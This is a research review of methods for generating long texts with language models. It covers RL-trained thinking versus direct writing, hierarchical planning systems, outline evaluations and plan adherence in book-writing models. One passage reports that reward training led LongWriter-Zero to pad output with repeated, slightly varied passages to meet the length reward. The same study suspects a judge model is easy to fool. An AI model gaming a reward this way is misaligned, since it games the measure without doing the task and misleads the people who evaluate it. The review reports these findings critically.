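Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used reinforcement learning instead of example texts. They started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model and trained two versions. One had to write a thinking passage before its answer, and the other had to answer directly. Both received three rewards:

- *Length*. Another model estimates a suitable range of words for each request. An output within the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit. If the lower limit is 2,700 words, an output of 1,350 words scores 0.5.
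- *Writing*. A version of Qwen2.5-72B, trained on human preferences between texts, scores overall quality.
- *Format*. A program checks that the output has the required parts and penalizes repetition.

The model writes a group of $G$ outputs for each request, and a reward counts only in relation to the rest of the group. If output $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage on that reward is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

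Training averages the advantages for length, writing and format, so that a reward with a large numerical range can't dominate the others.

The thinking version started with a writing reward close to zero because it first had to learn to produce the two parts, but it later overtook the direct version. Wu and colleagues compared both with six other models on Arena-Write, their own set of 100 writing requests, and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings. In the final table, the thinking version scored 1,221 and the direct version 668.

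On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 553 points means the higher-rated model should win about 96% of direct comparisons. But on WritingBench, where a model scores texts from 1 to 10 against criteria for each request, the same two versions received 8.12 and 8.04. The largest gap in any category was 0.4 points, on length requirements.

Wu and colleagues suspect that WritingBench's small judge model is easy to fool, and note that the benchmark contains less creative writing than real users ask for. Arena-Write's judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which they had built the writing reward. The thinking version earned more of that reward, so its lead on Arena-Write may partly reflect the same preferences. Human annotators compared the final LongWriter-Zero, which had extra pre-training on books and reports, with two other models, but did not compare the thinking and direct versions.

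Besides asking for a thinking passage, the thinking version's prompt told the model to consider coherence, tone and audience, and to review and refine its work. The direct version's prompt asked only for the finished text. A fairer test would give the direct version the same advice. It would also equalize computation, since the thinking version generates many extra tokens for each answer, for instance by letting the direct version write several texts and keep the best.

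### A plan that the story mostly follows

Wu and colleagues did not measure how closely the texts follow their thinking passages, but one of their samples allows a rough check. The request was for a very frightening ghost story of 400 words with clear logic. In its thinking passage, which is longer than 400 words, the model proposes a narrator who returns to a childhood home after ten years for a family heirloom. The narrator hears a child's laughter and finds a rocking chair and the ghost of a mother who died in childbirth.

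All of these elements appear in the story. But the narrator remembers sitting in the chair as a child while the mother hummed lullabies, even though the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The plan called for nostalgia, a death in childbirth, and a check for logical inconsistencies. The story followed the plan's content but still contradicted itself, apparently because the check failed or never took place.

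Much of the passage is also tentative. The model introduces several ideas with "maybe" and lists "possible plot points", so a reader can't always tell which ideas it chose.

Training with rewards can also produce bad habits. Wu and colleagues found that the model used stock openings such as "Early morning", added sophisticated words unnecessarily, and repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length. *POLARIS* later found duplicate lines in the model's stories, which is consistent with this repetition.

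### How much ordinary reasoning helps

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, compared existing models with and without thinking on two writing benchmarks and on AIME 25, a mathematics competition. Each cell gives the score without thinking, followed by the score with thinking.

| Model | WritingBench | HelloBench | AIME 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2, 71.8 | 71.9, 72.2 | 20.9, 67.3 |
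| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2, 79.1 | 79.8, 80.4 | 24.6, 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | 78.8, 79.0 | 77.4, 78.0 | 43.9, 87.5 |

The top row is the best controlled comparison because it uses one model with two prompts, while the other rows compare separately trained models. In every case, thinking raised the writing score by about 1% or less, which agrees with LongWriter-Zero's result on WritingBench. The large Elo gap on Arena-Write therefore looks like the exception, though a model trained specifically to plan its writing might gain more than these did.

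Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the thinking passages. In mathematics, checking answers and backing out of mistakes did much to produce correct results. In writing, the models mostly set subgoals and hardly ever checked their work for problems such as the mother in the ghost story.

To change this, the researchers built training examples in which a judge criticizes a draft and the writer turns the criticism into its own thoughts before revising. Qwen3-8B scored 80.7 on WritingBench when trained on these examples and 76.7 when trained only on the finished texts, without the thoughts. This four-point gain is several times larger than the gain from switching on ordinary thinking, which suggests that the content of the thoughts matters more than their presence.

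Thinking doesn't seem to make stories more varied either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3's stories more alike, and concluded that any effect on diversity is mild and depends on the model family.

### WriteHERE: planning while writing

An outline finished before the writing starts can't respond to anything that comes up during the writing. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a mystery novelist who discovers a new plot element in the middle of a chapter. The novelist must look up forensic facts, check them against the plot and work an explanation into the scene. Their system, WriteHERE, treats the request as one large task and splits it into three types of smaller task. *Retrieval* finds information, *reasoning* draws conclusions or makes decisions from what the system already knows, and *composition* writes text. A graph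 records which tasks depend on which, and the program repeats these steps:

1. It picks the task nearest the top of the graph whose prerequisites are complete.
2. If the task is simple enough, the program carries it out immediately.
3. If not, the model splits it into smaller tasks, labels each with its type and adds them to the graph.

Given a request for a long report on climate-change denial, WriteHERE might search for surveys, decide on three sections and write the first. It could then break the second section into searches and paragraphs, with the first already written. SeqPlan also alternated planning and writing when it generated sports reports, but its units were always paragraphs, while WriteHERE can divide a difficult section further than an easy one.

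The published algorithm adds tasks to the plan but has no step for deleting one. It changes the plan mainly by filling in details, so a poor decision about the overall structure may go uncorrected.

Xiong and colleagues tested the system on prompts for 2,000-word stories. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the stories in pairs, and a statistical model converted the results into scores. The ratio of two systems' scores estimates the first system's wins per loss against the second, ignoring ties. Agents' Room, a 2024 system, uses four agents to plan a story and then five others to write it.

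| System | With GPT-4o | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| WriteHERE | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| – whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| – no task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |

With GPT-4o, WriteHERE beats Agents' Room about 2.5 times for each loss. Most of that lead disappears when WriteHERE makes the whole plan in one step. Removing the task types hurts it more, and it then does worse than Agents' Room even though it still splits tasks repeatedly. For stories, WriteHERE uses only two task types, reasoning and composition, so the types mainly separate deciding what happens from writing it. That separation seems to have mattered more than planning in stages.

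WriteHERE's lead over Agents' Room grew with text length. At 2,000 words, the judge rated more than half of the pairs about equal, but at 4,000 and 8,000 words it favored WriteHERE more clearly. Direct generation was left out of this test because GPT-4o couldn't write texts that long in one attempt, a limit that newer models have largely overcome.

o1-preview graded the depth of reports on 100 real topics from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, WriteHERE scored 4.79, STORM (which writes from a fixed outline) scored 4.30, and WriteHERE's search agent without planning scored 3.74. Planning helped less with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. It raised the novelty score from 4.80 to 4.88 with R1, compared with 4.17 to 4.51 with GPT-4o. R1's reasoning may already include some of the planning, although scores so close to 5 leave little room to improve.

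Models judged all of these results. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more computation than direct generation, and their comparisons don't adjust for the difference.

### Better outlines without clearly better texts

In August 2026 Song compared seven ways of generating long texts, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four use outlines. SuperWriter lists paragraphs with fixed word counts, CogWriter plans in blocks, DOME divides a story into five acts, and StoryWriter arranges events. The other three are a direct request, a request to think step by step, and two rounds of self-revision. The model also scored the outlines from 1 to 5 and the texts from 0 to 10 on two sets of criteria, HANNA and WriteJudge.

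| Method | Outline | Text, HANNA | Text, WriteJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| Self-revision | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Step-by-step request | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| Direct request | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 |

The direct request had the worst outline score, yet its texts ranked first on WriteJudge and second on HANNA. Song reports correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 between outline and text rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, and concludes that researchers should evaluate outlines and texts separately. The averages in the table show even less agreement, with rank correlations of 0 for HANNA and −0.29 for WriteJudge, though seven averages are too few to establish either figure.

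The study has serious weaknesses, many of which Song points out. Each method produced only nine texts, and the scores vary so much from text to text that a gap of 0.09 doesn't show that one method is better than another. The same model wrote and judged all the texts. SuperWriter ran without its refinement stage, CogWriter without its constraints and StoryWriter without its writing agent, so the scores don't represent the full systems. The task was also unusual, because each method extracted an outline from an existing text and then expanded it, whereas a writer normally starts from a request.

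The outline scores are uncertain. In a second table, on a scale of 1 to 10, SuperWriter averages 6.8, the direct request 6.4 and CogWriter 6.0. The gap between SuperWriter and the direct request is much smaller than in the main table, and CogWriter falls from second place to last. Song also lists no outline format for the direct request, so it is unclear what its outline score measures. The study is therefore poor evidence that outlines are useless, but it shows why a good outline score can't replace a test of the finished text.

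### Outlines with newer models

In September 2026, Wan and Chen (2026) tested direct writing and outlines on stories of about 10,000 words, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. RollSum writes each chapter from an outline and a summary of the story so far, which it rewrites after each chapter. NSTAgent, their own system, replaces the summary with a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, such as an unanswered question. The study measures errors as contradictions per 10,000 words and quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

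| System | Errors, DeepSeek | Quality, DeepSeek | Errors, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.29 | 8.71 | 7.96 | 9.23 |
| DOME | 16.77 | 4.87 | 11.42 | 6.95 |
| StoryWriter | 11.80 | 7.35 | 7.68 | 8.41 |
| RollSum | 9.17 | 8.95 | 6.65 | 9.23 |
| NSTAgent | 6.39 | 9.00 | 6.83 | 9.26 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, an outline and summary left quality unchanged and reduced contradictions by about 16%. With DeepSeek, they improved quality slightly and hardly affected contradictions. The planning systems DOME and StoryWriter produced lower-quality text than direct writing with both models, as they did on HANNA in Song's study.

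The error counts in the table are many times higher than those Li and colleagues found for GPT-5 on the benchmark that Wan and Chen adapted. The counts seem to depend heavily on how errors are judged, so they are mainly useful for comparisons within the table.

NSTAgent comes close to testing the idea, discussed earlier, that long texts fail because nothing records what they have covered and what remains. Compared with RollSum, NSTAgent reduced contradictions by 30% with DeepSeek but gave no benefit with Luna. NSTAgent can also search earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them, so even the gain with DeepSeek may not come only from the record it keeps.

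Outlines had a clearer advantage in controlling length. When writing directly, DeepSeek came within 20% of the requested length on only 21% of first attempts, and Luna on 74%. Wan and Chen repeated failed attempts until they had a story of acceptable length, so the table understates the difficulty of controlling length without an outline.

Wan and Chen also used NSTAgent to generate stories of up to 100,000 words and found no noticeable decline in consistency or quality. When a judge read a whole story, it found fewer contradictions per 10,000 words as the story grew, because it missed more of them. They therefore counted errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, but checked those words against everything before them. They didn't compare these longer stories with ones written without an outline, so the results don't show whether the outline was necessary.

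None of these comparisons changes only the outline. Besides using an outline, RollSum writes in separate calls and carries a summary forward. Comparing it with a version that has those two features but no outline would show what the outline adds. The plan's level of detail may also matter. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) describes a system whose plan specifies what each story beat reveals or withholds and how it creates tension. The system ranked first on the leaderboard of EQ-Bench, a benchmark that includes creative writing, but the ranking is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the plan's effect.

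### Whether the text follows the outline

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that develops a book-writing model with 14 billion parameters, describe the model's training in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They turned about 6,000 public-domain books into summaries at several levels of detail, then taught the model to produce the summaries before the book. These plans made up 39% of all tokens in the training data, which gives an idea of how much computation such detailed planning adds.

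To write a new book, the model expands the request into a short preview, then a book plan, then chapter plans and chapters. The researchers scored how well each stage follows the one before, from 1 to 7, and converted the scores to percentages. A score of 50% is therefore the middle of the scale and does not mean that half of the planned events appear.

| Stage | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
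| Request to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

Much of the loss occurs before the model writes any prose, so a user who approves the preview may get a book plan that doesn't follow it. The last row is harder to interpret because a plan for a whole book contains much that doesn't belong in its first chapter.

Comparing each chapter with its own plan avoids that problem. The score was 73.1% for the first chapter, 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last. Some chapters in between scored as low as 37.2%. The first chapter has an advantage because its plan comes directly from the book plan and the model writes the chapter before planning the others. But scores also fell, unevenly, after the second chapter, and Zierstek and colleagues call the result insufficient for reliable book-length generation.

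Control weakened even though the model still attended strongly to its plans in later chapters, so a loss of attention alone does not explain the decline. About half of the attention during a chapter went to earlier parts of the context. The LaPA² experiments showed that attention to a prefix can also fall without a loss of control.

This is one fairly small model, and larger ones may follow their outlines better. Wan and Chen's scores for contradictions and quality don't show whether GPT-5.6 Luna's chapters followed the outline, because a story can be consistent and well written even if it departs from its plan.

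Training can reward a model for following its plan. In a later stage of training, Liu and colleagues gave a thought about revision a positive score only if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text. On WritingBench requests, the average combined score for these three conditions rose from 0.66 to 0.81. This score is close to what the reward trained directly, and it doesn't show how much the third condition improved. Quality on WritingBench rose less, from 82.2 to 83.8.

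A study of image generators suggests how to find the source of the remaining failures. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) replaced the text that a generator writes before drawing and kept everything else the same. Empty prose of the same length gave no benefit, while one informative sentence from an unrelated model worked as well as the generator's own plan. When they edited individual details of the plan, only colour changes reliably appeared in the picture. They found the same limit when they put the same sentences in the user's request, so the fault lay with the generator rather than the use of a plan.

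Researchers could apply that control to long texts by giving the model a chapter plan it had failed to follow, this time as a direct request. If the model then wrote the planned events, the failure would lie in how it uses a plan within a long context. If it still left them out, a better outline would be unlikely to help.
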